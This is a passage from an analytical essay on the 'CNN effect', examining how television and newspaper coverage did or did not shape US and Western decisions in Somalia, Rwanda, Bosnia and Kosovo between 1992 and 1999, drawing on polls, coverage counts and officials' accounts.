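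Most Americans supported the original purpose of the mission even after the pictures appeared. In a late October poll, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Americans View Troop Deployments Cautiously* (1993), 56 percent still approved of sending American forces to Africa or Asia to prevent famine. In December 1992, a Gallup poll had found that 59 percent wanted the troops in Somalia to stick to humanitarian relief. The public had agreed to feed people and then found its soldiers fighting a warlord, and Clinton did little to explain how one had led to the other. Support was falling well before October. Strobel argues in his book on the subject that the pictures came when there was already a gap between what people had expected and what they were getting, and that there is no evidence that the pictures created it.

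Clinton first responded by announcing that he would send 1,700 more Army troops with 104 armoured vehicles, an aircraft carrier, and 3,600 Marines on ships offshore, to protect the forces already there until they left. Some in the Pentagon wanted to hit back much harder, and McCaffrey argued for prompt air strikes, including by B-52 bombers, on Aideed's equipment stores. Powell's doubt that pictures of casualties automatically weaken support applies here, since the same film could have been used to argue for revenge. Officials decided against revenge because, as the White House press secretary Dee Dee Myers put it, going after Aideed wasn't "worth a lot of American lives".

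The events of the first week of October made the policy of withdrawal faster and firmer. In September, the proposals for leaving had depended on a cease-fire, replacements from other countries, or Aideed going into exile. On 7 October, Clinton publicly set a withdrawal date that did not depend on any of these conditions, and in the middle of the month the Senate voted for the same date. This is better described as an accelerant effect than as a reversal of policy. It is uncertain how much of the effect came from the pictures, because the public learned of the eighteen deaths, the captured pilot and the desecrated body at almost the same time. Eighteen deaths in a mission that Congress already wanted to end would have caused a political crisis even without the film. The film probably made the crisis worse, and American officials still remembered it six months later, when they had to decide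 what to do about Rwanda.

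## Rwanda, 1994: coverage of a genocide without intervention

Six months after the battle in Mogadishu, Rwandan soldiers and militias began to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. In about a hundred days they killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, and no American troops went to stop them. In *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It*, Lyn Graybill describes how she looked at what the networks had broadcast and gave up the common belief that this was the CNN effect in reverse. According to that belief, the American government intervened in Somalia because the public saw people starving, but stayed out of Rwanda because the public did not see the murders.

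### What happened, and what the networks showed

Rwanda's Hutu-led government had fought a low-level civil war since 1990 against the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel force based in Uganda. In 1993 the two sides signed an agreement to share power, and about 2,500 UN peacekeepers came to monitor the cease-fire. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane over the capital, Kigali. Within thirty minutes soldiers and Hutu militias had set up roadblocks and were going door to door with lists they had prepared, looking for Tutsis and for Hutus who supported the agreement. The peacekeepers' mandate did not allow them to intervene.

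| 1994 | Events and decisions | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Rwandan soldiers murder ten Belgian peacekeepers | ABC gives the plane crash 20 seconds, CBS and NBC 15 each |
| 11–12 April | | ABC runs a story of over two minutes; the French newspaper *Libération* calls the killing genocide |
| Mid-April | Belgium withdraws from the UN force | Coverage drops as foreigners leave the country |
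| 21 April | The Security Council votes to cut the force to 270 | |
| 3 May | Clinton signs a directive restricting American involvement in UN peacekeeping | |
| 7 May | | ABC reports that the massacres may be a premeditated political act |
| 13 May | Two senators ask the White House to support sending UN troops | Correspondents are arriving from South Africa, and coverage grows |
| 18 July | The RPF, holding most of the country, declares a cease-fire | Coverage is near its peak, mostly from refugee camps in Zaire |
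| 22 July | Clinton announces an airlift for the refugees | |

The Security Council reversed itself in mid-May and authorised 5,500 troops, but governments were so slow to provide and equip them that few arrived before the killing ended. France sent its own force to the south-west in late June, when most of the victims were already dead.

The American media covered the violence in Rwanda. Strobel's *Late-Breaking Foreign Policy* (1997) concluded that the networks' evening news covered Rwanda more heavily in April and May 1994 than it had covered Somalia in 1992, excluding coverage of the troop deployment that December. *Between Victims and Perpetrators*, Hirji's study of the *New York Times*, found that the newspaper covered events in Rwanda on every day of the violence. If the amount of coverage decided where American troops went, they would have been more likely to go to Rwanda than to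 Somalia.

Somalia is a low standard for comparison, though, because the networks had barely covered it for much of 1992. Strobel's comparison also counts stories that mentioned Rwanda, whatever their subject. In the first days, these stories were mainly about the escape of Americans and Europeans. Coverage fell steeply once the foreigners were out, during some of the worst weeks of the killing. Americans heard a fair amount about Rwanda that spring but saw very little of the genocide itself, so the common belief is wrong about the amount of news but closer to the truth about its content.

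### Why the coverage put little pressure on Washington

Only two international journalists, Lindsey Hilsum and Katrin van der Schoot, were in Rwanda when the genocide began. The killers murdered at least fourteen Rwandan reporters and editors to keep the news from getting out. Many of the correspondents who covered Africa were in South Africa for the election that made Nelson Mandela president, and several came north only after his inauguration on 10 May. Even then, most of them thought Rwanda too dangerous and reported from the shore of Lake Victoria, where thousands of corpses were washing in from the river. The pictures were horrifying, but they did not show who had killed these people or whether anyone could have prevented the killings.

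The reporters' explanations were often wrong. According to the political scientist Alan Kuperman, whose work Graybill cites, early stories described a two-sided civil war that the Tutsis were winning. The mistake was easy to make because the RPF had gone back to war and was advancing, but the massacres were a separate campaign against civilians. On 12 April the *New York Times* reported that the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, had died because she was a Tutsi. She was a Hutu, and a reporter who knew that might have asked why Hutu extremists were killing Hutu politicians. The interim government said that the violence was a spontaneous outburst of anger at the president's death, and most journalists knew too little about Rwanda to doubt it.

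Calling the genocide a civil war made it easier to stay out. The journalist Philip Gourevitch told PBS that in a civil war soldiers fight soldiers, and foreign policy officials regard it as another state's internal affair. In a genocide, he said, the killers often ignore the opposing army and go to people's homes to murder children and grandmothers. In April, Clinton called on both sides to stop the violence, a request suited to a war between two armies. His officials avoided using the word "genocide" in public until June.

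Several studies have tried to explain why so many journalists missed the genocidal intent. In *The Invisible Genocide*, Harvey reviewed the nightly broadcasts of ABC, CBS and NBC from 6 April to 18 July and found misreported facts and stereotypes of "tribal warfare". A similarly titled research review, *An invisible genocide*, blames a mixture of racism, lack of interest in Africa, a shortage of images and uncritical reporting. Racism and ignorance among Western journalists are probably part of the explanation, but African newspapers missed the intent too. Chambers and Wahutu (2024) compared regional newspapers with the broadcasts of RTLM, the Rwandan radio station that incited the killing. They argue that RTLM framed its messages in a way that camouflaged the genocide, and that its account of events resembled the one in newspapers outside Rwanda.

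Newspaper editors were offered a correct account of the killing within days. Roger Winter, the director of the US Committee for Refugees, had just returned from Rwanda and wrote an article explaining that extremists were using ethnicity in a plot to hold on to power. Most American papers turned it down, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The Toronto *Globe and Mail* published it on 14 April, a week before the Security Council voted to cut the UN force.

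The networks had relied on a few legislators to make the Somali famine a Washington story, but almost no one in Congress did the same for Rwanda. Nine members of the House subcommittee on Africa wrote to Clinton asking for an active American role "short of committing U.S. troops". On 13 May, Senators Paul Simon, who had pressed for action in Somalia, and James Jeffords asked the White House to get the Security Council to send soldiers. Clinton took twenty-seven days to reply. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said on television that he saw no national interest in Rwanda and hoped the United States would not get involved. With so few objections in Washington, the news contained little criticism of the president's policy, as indexing would predict. Reporters did not mention that the Genocide Convention obliged the United States to prevent genocide as well as punish it.

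Some officials in the executive branch opposed the policy of non-intervention but were too junior to change it. George Moose, the State Department's top official for Africa, and his deputy, Prudence Bushnell, wanted a larger UN force with a stronger mandate. Their superiors took little notice. When the departments met to discuss Rwanda, the Pentagon sent some of its most senior people to argue against involvement. Bushnell, who led the State Department's task force on Rwanda, told American RadioWorks of her anger at having to work within that policy and said she would never take such a job again.

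In Robinson's terms, the policy was certain and the early coverage was mostly distancing. The case fits his model, but it cannot show which condition mattered more, because both made intervention less likely.

### The refugee camps and the airlift

The RPF's victory ended the genocide in July. As the rebels advanced, huge numbers of Hutus fled into Zaire, fearing revenge, and cholera and dysentery spread through the crowded camps around Goma. Reporters could work there, and the story was simple to tell. Livingston and Todd Eachus found that ABC gave almost half of its Rwanda coverage to the refugees and CNN nearly 70 percent. American nightly news carried about 15 percent more reports on the refugees than it had on the genocide, which killed at least five times as many people as disease and violence did in the camps.

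This time the government acted quickly. On 22 July Clinton announced that the American military would fly in food and supplies for the relief agencies and help secure Kigali's airport. A senior official told Strobel that the earlier film of bodies in the river had not provoked an intervention but that the refugee camps "were a different matter". The official said the crisis was almost ideally suited to what the United States could do fast, in a basically harmless setting. Nik Gowing described the response as a visible, low-risk effort that governments designed to persuade the public that they were doing something.

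Graybill interprets the July coverage as another case of journalists following the government, which had put the refugees on its agenda as a problem it could solve, perhaps out of guilt. But she does not show that the government moved first. Gowing thought the pictures of cholera victims came before the response, and the official's remark to Strobel suggests that they had some influence. As with the Kurds in 1991, the disaster produced the pictures and the need for help in the same weeks. The coverage quite possibly had a modest agenda-setting effect, since the political risk was low. If so, it led the United States to feed people after a genocide it had not acted to stop, despite much more serious pictures.

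The refugees also included many of the killers. Television showed the refugees as victims of hunger and disease, and Clinton encouraged the confusion on 23 July by saying that the previous government had slaughtered large numbers of people "and so those who survived fled". Most survivors of the genocide were Tutsis, while most people in the camps were Hutus who had fled the army that ended it.

Graybill uses Judith Murison's distinction between "Helpless Africa" and "Hopeless Africa" to explain why outsiders respond to some African crises and not others. "Helpless Africa" includes starving children and cholera patients, whom outsiders can help in obvious ways. "Hopeless Africa" includes conflicts blamed on ancient hatreds, which seem beyond help, so nobody is held responsible for failing to act. The hatreds in Rwanda were not ancient. Hutus and Tutsis had intermingled so much that ethnographers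 no longer treated them as distinct ethnic groups, and the first recorded case of systematic political violence between them was in 1959.

### Would better reporting have changed the decision?

Many journalists believe their profession is partly to blame. On the twentieth anniversary, IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, carried an International Press Institute article whose headline said that Western coverage had contributed to international indifference and inaction. *The Media and the Rwanda Genocide* (Thompson, 2007) collects essays by Rwandan and Western journalists and by scholars. Its publisher says the international media "either ignored or seriously misconstrued" the genocide. Strobel's comparison makes it hard to argue that they ignored it, but the charge that they seriously misconstrued it is fair. The contributors do not all think the media's failure was decisive. Livingston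 holds both the American government and the American media responsible, and Kuperman severely criticizes the reporting but doubts that any realistic intervention could have saved most of the victims.

Opinion polls provide the best argument that the misreporting mattered. In a 1994 survey reported by Steven Kull and I. M. Destler, 65 percent of Americans said the United States should intervene to stop genocide, with 31 percent saying always and 34 percent saying in most cases. Kull and Destler found that people would accept American deaths if the operation was likely to succeed. Bruce Jentleson and Rebecca Britton found that during the Rwandan crisis three quarters of the public supported intervention for humanitarian relief, but only 43 percent supported using force to change how another country is governed, which is how intervention in a civil war tends to look. By describing the genocide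 as a civil war, reporters put it in the category where Americans were less willing to act.

The 65 percent were answering a general question, though, and their answer did not commit them to anything. Rwanda lacked salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or act. Graybill notes that Americans did not feel strongly enough about it to protest or demand action. Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch recalled that when her organisation met Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, he told them to make more noise. Lake may have meant that public pressure would help him argue for action. He may also have been giving his visitors a polite excuse. Graybill thinks Clinton may have misjudged the public, but even a president who reads such a poll correctly can conclude that ignoring it will not hurt him politically.

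The US government already knew most of what better reporting could have told it. In January 1994 the commander of the UN force, Roméo Dallaire, warned headquarters in New York of a plan to exterminate Tutsis, and the American ambassador in Kigali learned of the warning. A CIA analysis the same month predicted that half a million people might die if the war resumed. James Woods, a senior Pentagon official for Africa, said that by the second week of the killing the US government knew that it was planned and that the Rwandan government was behind it. Samantha Power, who wrote a history of American responses to genocide, told Frontline's *Ghosts of Rwanda* that policymakers knew the scale of the killing in the early weeks and had aimed from the start to stay out. The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* calls staying out a conscious choice and traces the policy to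 well before April. The mass killings in neighbouring Burundi in late 1993 had not led to an intervention either.

It is less certain what President Clinton himself understood. In The Atlantic (2001), Power describes notes that Clinton later made on some articles about the genocide, including "How did this happen?" in one margin. His outrage seems to show that vivid and accurate reporting could move him, much as the cable about Somali refugees had moved Bush, but Power is sceptical because Clinton had shown almost no interest in stopping the genocide while it was going on. By the time he read the articles, he could be upset about Rwanda without having to risk any soldiers.

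By April 1994, the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Mogadishu had made the risk of intervening look unacceptable. Presidential Decision Directive 25, which Clinton signed on 3 May, made the caution learned in Somalia official policy. Officials had to weigh American interests, the costs and the prospects of getting out before they supported a UN peacekeeping operation, and the tests were stricter if Americans were to take part. Graybill reads the directive as limiting humanitarian intervention to places where the United States has a vital national interest, which is somewhat stronger than its wording. She is right that Rwanda would have failed such a test, because the United States had no bases, important trade or key alliance there. But Clinton signed the directive twelve days after the Security Council had cut the UN force, so it cannot have caused that decision. It reinforced existing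 caution by making it harder for officials like Bushnell to argue for an exception.

Kuperman argues that Washington could not have been sure of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, which is close to Woods's "second week". He estimates that nearly half of the eventual Tutsi victims were dead by then. Even a large American force ordered on that date would have needed weeks to arrive, and he thinks it would have saved about 125,000 people, or a quarter of those who died. Dallaire believed that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have stopped most of the killing if they had come early. Neither estimate can be checked. Kuperman's dates matter more than his totals for the argument about the media, because they mean that reporting would have had to be accurate, prominent and politically effective within about two weeks, in a country that most reporters could not safely enter.

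Better coverage is therefore very unlikely to have brought American combat troops to Rwanda in time, but it might have affected decisions that demanded less of the United States. Before 21 April, the United States could have opposed cutting the UN force. Afterwards, it could have jammed RTLM's broadcasts or helped other countries' soldiers get there sooner. Moose and Bushnell were already arguing for a stronger UN force. During the Somalia crisis, officials in a similar position had used television to get their superiors' attention and had won an airlift. An accurate account of the genocide on the evening news in the second week of April would have given Moose and Bushnell a better chance of keeping the peacekeepers in Kigali, where they were protecting thousands of people.

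## Bosnia, 1992 to 1995: three years of coverage before the bombing

Reporters misread the Rwandan genocide and could barely film it. In Bosnia they had satellite dishes in the capital and sent out pictures of the killing for more than three years, while Western governments tried hard to stay out of the war. Roy Gutman, an American journalist who won a Pulitzer Prize for his reports from Bosnia, called the killing there the first genocide that journalists had reported as it happened and that governments had not stopped.

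The war began in the spring of 1992, when Bosnia left the collapsing Yugoslav federation. Bosnian Serb forces, supported by Serbia, besieged the capital, Sarajevo, and killed or drove out the Muslims and Croats in the territory they wanted, a campaign that became known as ethnic cleansing. Ivo Daalder, who later handled Bosnia policy at the White House, describes the West's early response in a chapter put online by Brookings (2016). Governments condemned the Serbs, placed a total economic embargo on Serbia and Montenegro, sought a settlement acceptable to all sides, and sent a UN force of nearly 9,000 to protect aid deliveries. The UN soldiers were not there to fight the Serbs, and their presence soon discouraged others from doing so, because the Serbs could easily take them hostage.

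### The detention camps, August 1992

On 2 August 1992 Gutman reported in the newspaper *Newsday* that the Bosnian Serbs were running camps where guards killed prisoners every day. Four days later the British company ITN broadcast film of emaciated men, some behind barbed wire, at the camps of Omarska and Trnopolje. President Bush called a press conference and demanded access to all the camps. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, put off his holiday to chair an emergency meeting, at which one official noticed "a perceived need to respond, but not a crusading zeal".

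Gowing (1994) reports in *Real Time Television Coverage of Armed Conflicts and Diplomatic Crises* that governments had already heard much of this. The UN refugee agency said it had sent other international bodies a memorandum on 3 July about abuses in four camps. John Fox, a State Department planner, said that the American government had credible reports by June or July. Newspapers in Philadelphia and London had printed accounts too. Lawrence Eagleburger, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, dismissed talk of a cover-up as "baloney", and British officials said they had never seen the UN memorandum. After Gutman's article, the State Department's spokesman confirmed that it had similar reports, but a colleague backtracked the next day. Governments responded seriously only after the film. Thierry Germond of the Red Cross told Gowing that they then put the prisoners at the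 top of their agenda for several weeks, and would not have done so without the pictures.

This is good evidence of an agenda-setting effect, at least in Washington, where officials had known most of the facts for weeks but did little until the film appeared. The film also saved some prisoners. At a conference in London later that month, the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic, promised to close the camps, and Omarska soon shut, though guards killed more people there first. The Red Cross eventually took many survivors abroad, but some of its staff feared that this had helped the Serbs empty the region of Muslims.

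None of it committed a Western government to fighting. One British official described the London conference to Gowing as "stalling machinery". Eagleburger told Strobel that the reports had made the Bush administration "damn uncomfortable", but that the administration had largely decided to stay out militarily and no story could change that. Warren Zimmermann, the last American ambassador to Yugoslavia, thought Bush would have stayed out even if television had shown Serb atrocities around the clock.

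### What officials told Gowing

Gowing, ITN's diplomatic editor, wrote his study during a fellowship at Harvard in the spring of 1994. He drew on more than a hundred interviews with senior politicians, officials and military officers in several countries. Some spoke on the record, including Bush's former press secretary Marlin Fitzwater, Britain's UN ambassador David Hannay and Kofi Annan, then head of UN peacekeeping. Many others would talk only anonymously.

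They agreed that they often learned of events from television before their own diplomats reported them, and many said that the pictures upset them. But they mostly denied that the coverage changed what they did. A British official called the usual response "pseudo decisions for pseudo action", meaning a declaration of outrage or a small measure that did not change policy. In closed meetings of European and NATO ministers, participants openly asked whether they had to be seen responding to the latest footage or could wait for its effect to fade.

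The best-known gesture was the evacuation of Irma Hadzimuratovic, a five-year-old with shrapnel in her spine after a mortar attack on Sarajevo in July 1993. The attack had received three lines in a news agency report. On 7 August her doctor went to the BBC's office to tell her story. News was scarce during the holiday season, and British editors made her the issue of the week. Within two days the prime minister, John Major, had organised a military flight for Irma and 40 other patients. UN staff complained that Britain was ignoring their list of 400 deserving cases. The flight probably prevented several deaths, and the publicity brought the UN refugee agency offers of 1,800 hospital beds around the world, but the shelling of Sarajevo continued.

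Most of the ministers who responded to such reports had probably not seen them. British ministers had televisions in their offices but hardly ever switched them on. Pressure reached them through newspaper columns, members of Parliament, colleagues and their own families. According to his adviser George Stephanopoulos, President Clinton paid real attention to newspaper columnists. Coverage could therefore matter politically even when most of the public took little notice, as long as a few hundred influential people were angry.

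Officials had an obvious interest in telling Gowing that television had not swayed them. Barbara McDougall, Canada's foreign minister for much of this period, did not believe counterparts who claimed not to watch, because she had heard them discussing what they had seen on CNN and the BBC. But Gowing, a television journalist, had no professional reason to play down television's influence. He had confronted Karadzic in London and got ITN permission to visit the camps, which helped it obtain the most famous pictures of the war. His conclusion that those pictures changed little therefore deserves some extra weight.

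His study also includes a case in which pictures produced much more than a gesture. In the spring of 1993 Serb forces were closing in on Srebrenica, an eastern town where tens of thousands of Muslims had taken refuge. The UN commander, General Philippe Morillon, went there without orders and told the crowd that he would not desert them. Tony Birtley, a freelance cameraman, got in on a Bosnian army helicopter and smuggled out film of the hunger and squalor. The major powers opposed making the town a protected zone because nobody could say how to defend one. But smaller countries on the Security Council had few diplomats and spies of their own and relied on television for information. Led by Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, they pushed through a resolution on 16 April that made Srebrenica a "safe area". Hannay said the pictures had "tipped the resistance". Other safe areas followed, including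 the town of Gorazde.

Robinson complains that Gowing allows for rare changes in a government's overall strategy but never defines the term, and the safe areas show why a definition matters. They look like a tactical concession, because the great powers still did not intend to fight for them. The first UN force to guard Srebrenica consisted of about 150 Canadian soldiers. Yet the UN had now made a promise in front of the cameras that it lacked the means to keep. Arria said afterwards that he had not known they were creating a trap.

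Pictures could also make intervention less likely. On 22 April 1993 British soldiers and a camera crew entered the village of Ahmici and found the charred bodies of Muslims whom Croat forces had burned alive. Support for air strikes on the Serbs had been growing in London. Cabinet ministers already knew about Croat attacks, but many other politicians did not, and those politicians now had second thoughts about bombing only one of the guilty sides. The British government rejected air strikes, and a senior Downing Street official told Gowing that pictures like these had made that decision easier.

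### The market shelling of February 1994

On 5 February 1994 a mortar shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, and television showed the torn bodies. Four days later NATO told the Bosnian Serbs to pull back the heavy weapons around the city or face air strikes. This was a much larger commitment than an airlift for the wounded, because if the Serbs refused, NATO would have to risk its pilots, and the Serbs might take revenge on the UN soldiers on the ground.

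The change of policy had started before the shell landed. France had been demanding tougher American action since December, and Hurd had taken the same message to Washington the week before. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had just given his colleagues a plan for a more active policy, largely because quarrels over Bosnia were damaging NATO. One senior official told Strobel that he was in a meeting about the plan when the news arrived and worried people would mistake the plan for a response to the massacre. NATO already had aircraft in Italy and a bombing plan from a crisis the previous summer.

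According to Strobel, the pictures compressed an argument that might have lasted months into a few days, which is an accelerant effect. Graham Allison, an assistant secretary of defense at the time, went further and told Gowing that American policy would not have changed without the pictures. Gowing's comparison with an earlier attack seems to support Allison. In April 1993 Serb shells killed 56 people in Srebrenica, no camera recorded it, and there was no dramatic response. But there was also no French campaign for action and no bombing plan at that time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pictures.

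Within three days American television had almost dropped Bosnia in favour of snowstorms and a scandal involving two figure skaters. Officials in Washington began to hint that they might interpret the ultimatum loosely. The administration then denied this, and Clinton backed the threat in a national broadcast. The Serbs withdrew their guns or put them under UN supervision. The pictures may have helped produce the ultimatum, but they had largely disappeared from American screens by the time Clinton had to decide whether to stand by it.

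NATO bombed a few targets later that year, when Serb assaults on the safe areas of Gorazde in April and Bihac in December pushed a reluctant UN commander to act. Danner (1998), in *Bosnia*, calls this "pinprick bombing". The Serbs responded by seizing UN soldiers, and the bombing stopped. By the following May this cycle had paralysed Western policy, and General Rupert Smith, the new UN commander in Bosnia, was determined to break it. After NATO struck near the Serb headquarters at Pale, the Serbs again took peacekeepers hostage, and Western governments had to spend much of June getting them back.

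### Srebrenica and the threat over Gorazde, July 1995

Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. A Dutch battalion of 450 was guarding the town, and its requests for air support went up a chain of superiors who feared provoking more hostage-taking. According to *Responsibility of Command*, a military study of the air operations, about sixty NATO aircraft circled over the Adriatic for some four hours on the morning of 11 July, waiting for a Serb attack that would meet the UN's conditions. They ran low on fuel and turned for home, and the final assault began soon afterwards. The town fell that day. Over the next days Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

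On 23 July the United States threatened to use air strikes if the Serbs attacked Gorazde. Robinson studied the twelve days before the threat. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* together ran an average of 8 articles a day from 11 to 18 July, ten times the rate he had found before Bush sent troops to Somalia. CBS led its evening news with Srebrenica from 11 to 14 July. Journalists sympathised with the refugees and were scathing about Western policy, which they called "sickly" and "one humiliation after another". Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to answer an attack on Gorazde with force. Both conditions in Robinson's model, critical coverage and an uncertain policy, were therefore present. He checked this result against accounts of the decision by the journalist Bob Woodward and by Richard Holbrooke, the State Department's top official for Europe, which both mention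 the media's influence. He concluded that coverage was probably a key factor in the threat.

Robinson chose Bosnia as a hard case for the CNN effect because there was already a widely accepted explanation that had little to do with the news. In that account, Washington acted because the UN mission was about to collapse. Holbrooke is also a leading source for this view.

France and Britain had large contingents in the UN force. After the hostage crisis, President Jacques Chirac and his colleagues concluded that their soldiers were achieving little and embarrassing their governments. *Slouching Towards Dayton* (Danner, 1998) recounts that they talked more and more insistently of bringing the soldiers home before winter, which meant starting by late summer. NATO had a secret 1,500-page plan for getting the UN out, and the United States had promised to take part with as many as 25,000 troops.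 Clinton therefore might have to send an army into Bosnia to help the UN leave in defeat. For three years, doing little had been the safest course for an American president. Now, if the allies withdrew, it would put American soldiers on the ground, so bombing began to look less dangerous.

Passing a hard test supports a theory more than passing an easy one, but only if the evidence would have looked different had the theory been wrong. Here it would have looked much the same. When an army overruns a town under UN protection, newspapers put it on the front page and blame the governments responsible, and those governments argue about what to do next. This would have happened in July 1995 even if nobody in the White House had cared about CBS's coverage.

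The dates are more helpful, and they mostly favour the explanation based on the UN's collapse. Daalder, in Frontline's *Interview with Ivo Daalder*, says that Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, was pressing for a new Bosnia policy in the spring. *Responsibility of Command* cites a *Washington Post* report that dated the key decision to June, and Woodward's account, which credits the hostage crisis with getting the president's attention. It also finds that by early July the air commanders had probably briefed Lake on their plan for a large bombing campaign. America's top military officer, General John Shalikashvili, seems to have based his proposal to his British and French counterparts in London on 16 July on that plan. The administration was therefore moving towards force before Srebrenica fell, and the bombing plan predated the coverage of the town's fall.

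The state of the UN mission also explains the choice of Gorazde better than sympathy for victims does. A British battalion was stationed there, so a Serb attack would have endangered British soldiers and could have hastened the withdrawal that Washington feared. The threat of 23 July did not cover Zepa, a smaller safe area that the Serbs also took that month. Responsible Statecraft quotes a National Security Council discussion paper of 17 July that was optimistic about the fall of Srebrenica and Zepa, which the administration was condemning in public. After nearly a week of harrowing reports, at least some of Clinton's staff were still considering which map would make a settlement easier.

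The coverage may still have influenced Clinton. The plans of June and early July did not commit him to defending any particular town, and he made that commitment less than two weeks after a humiliation that had filled the news. Madeleine Albright, then his ambassador to the UN, warned him that Bosnia would absorb his re-election campaign. She wrote, in a passage quoted in the State Department's *July 1995 Massacre in Srebrenica*, that the administration's foreign policy would be judged by its response. Robinson's model describes this kind of fear, though here it was probably a fear of commentators and opponents more than of ordinary voters. Surveys cited in *Responsibility of Command* found that usually only 10 to 15 percent of Americans followed Bosnia very closely. The figure peaked at 24 percent in June, when the Serbs shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, and Marines rescued him.

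Coverage probably helped make a second Srebrenica unacceptable and brought forward the decision on Gorazde. The approaching collapse of the UN mission better explains why the United States was ready to use force at all. Coverage may have been a "key factor", as Robinson argues, but his evidence does not establish it.

The earlier years of the war also fit his model well. In August 1992 the pictures were at least as shocking as those of July 1995, but the Bush administration had already made up its mind and offered only gestures. In February 1994 and July 1995 the Clinton administration was already reconsidering its policy, and it issued threats. Coverage alone cannot explain why the West finally acted, because it had been harrowing since the first summer. The difference by the time the West acted was that staying out had become more damaging.

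The two years in between fit the model less well. Participants at a conference of former decision-makers described a policy vacuum from the spring of 1993 until after Srebrenica fell (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). Jenonne Walker, who had worked in the White House, said "fake policy" filled it. If policy was uncertain for that long and critical coverage was frequent, the model seems to predict intervention well before 1995. Robinson could reply that governments without a plan for ending the war were still certain that they would not fight in it, and Gowing's officials did boast of their "iron will". But then a researcher can describe the same government as certain or uncertain, depending on which question he asks about its policy, and a single success for the model cannot settle which question is right.

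### The second market shelling and the air campaign

On 28 August 1995, mortar rounds landed near the same Sarajevo market, killing 37 people and wounding about 90. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, UN analysts concluded beyond reasonable doubt that the rounds had come from Serb territory, a conclusion they had not been able to reach about the February 1994 shell. NATO began a bombing campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, on 30 August. Its earlier strikes had been short and limited, and a 2017 book chapter from Brookings calls the campaign a dramatic escalation in length and scale.

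Fewer people had died than in February 1994, but the response was far larger. Clinton's spokesman, Michael McCurry, told Strobel that the pictures had less impact this time because people had seen such things before. He said NATO bombed because it had promised a few weeks earlier to protect the remaining safe areas from the air and would have lost all credibility by doing nothing. A spokesman would naturally prefer that explanation, but it fits what happened in 1994, when governments had made no such promise and responded to the deaths of 68 people with only an ultimatum.

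In his later overview for E-International Relations, Robinson lists Deliberate Force among the uses of air power that media pressure could at best have triggered, but his study covers only the threat of 23 July. Coverage could have contributed to the bombing indirectly, by helping to produce the threat over Gorazde, which grew into the promise that NATO felt bound to keep. That is a smaller role than the pictures of the market might suggest, and the bombing was not the only thing that ended the war. The UK government's *Bosnia Herzegovina case study* gives more credit to Europe and the United States finally agreeing with each other, and to military events on the ground. Clinton eventually sent 20,000 American soldiers to Bosnia to enforce a peace agreement that the warring sides had already signed.

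## Kosovo, 1998 to 1999: massacre reports, the air war and the refusal of ground troops

The negotiators who ended the Bosnian war in 1995 left Kosovo off the agenda. About 90 percent of the people in this Serbian province were ethnic Albanians, and Slobodan Milosevic, now president of what remained of Yugoslavia, had taken away its autonomy in 1989. In the Frontline documentary *War in Europe* (Boyer, Kirk and Young, 2000), Ivo Daalder says that many Kosovo Albanians concluded from Bosnia that the West paid attention only to people who fought. By early 1998 a guerrilla force, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), was killing Serb policemen, and Serb forces were taking revenge on villages. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999, but it never sent ground troops to fight.

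The political communication scholar Babak Bahador argues that news coverage helped push Western governments into this war. Robinson found that much heavier coverage after the war began could not push them into invading. Both could be right, because they studied different decisions.

### Three massacres and the threat of force

Bahador's *The CNN Effect in Action* (2007), which began as the doctoral thesis *The impact of globalization on war* (2005), compares coverage of Kosovo with Western policy over the fifteen months before the bombing. Malinowski's *Wpływ efektu CNN na odbiór wydarzeń w Kosowie* (2009) reprints Bahador's weekly totals for the main evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN. From March 1998 to 20 March 1999, the four networks gave Kosovo about 1,062 minutes, or 3 percent of their news time. Nearly half of those minutes came in the four weeks after each of three massacres, twelve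 weeks in all.

| Killings | Network minutes that week | Minutes in each of the next three weeks | Western decisions that followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drenica, from 28 February 1998 | 0 | 35, 40, 25 | UN sanctions in March; Washington rejects air strikes in May |
| Gornje Obrinje, 26 September 1998 | 21 | 61, 85, 88 | NATO authorises bombing on 13 October; Milosevic accepts a cease-fire and unarmed monitors |
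| Racak, 15 January 1999 | 10 | 58, 34, 43 | NATO authorises bombing again on 30 January; peace talks open at Rambouillet, near Paris |

In Drenica, a rebel stronghold, Serb forces killed 24 Albanians and, a few days later, more than 50 members of one rebel leader's family. The authorities sealed off the area until 8 March, when they let journalists in to show them what happened to terrorists. The journalists filmed wrecked houses and frightened villagers. Of the 22 network stories in the following week, Bahador classed nine as taking the Albanian side, one as taking the Serb side and eleven as giving both. After Serb forces killed about 35 villagers, some of them small children, at Gornje Obrinje, 17 of 22 stories took the Albanian side and none took the Serb side. The counts show growing sympathy with the victims, but they don't measure how often reporters blamed Western governments for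 doing nothing, which Robinson's model also requires.

The weekly totals support Bahador's argument less well than the table suggests. Several of the heaviest weeks came when Western governments were making news. Coverage reached 88 minutes in the week NATO voted to authorise bombing, 86 as the talks at Rambouillet neared their deadline, and 80 in the last full week before the war. The week of a NATO air exercise near Kosovo's borders in June 1998 had 49 minutes, more than any week since Drenica. The networks therefore responded to official action at least as strongly as to massacres, as indexing would predict, and some of the apparent reaction to Gornje Obrinje was to NATO's threat.

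The summer of 1998 is better evidence for Bahador. A Serb offensive that spring and summer drove about a quarter of a million Albanians from their homes, one village after another. *The Path to Crisis*, Gellman's (1999) reconstruction for the *Washington Post*, reports that NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, often repeated a Serb diplomat's joke that "a village a day keeps NATO away". From 9 August to 5 September the four networks together spent 70 seconds on Kosovo. They were also covering the bombing of two embassies in Africa and President Clinton's testimony about Monica Lewinsky. NATO did not act, though its members were also arguing over whether they could use force without the Security Council's approval.

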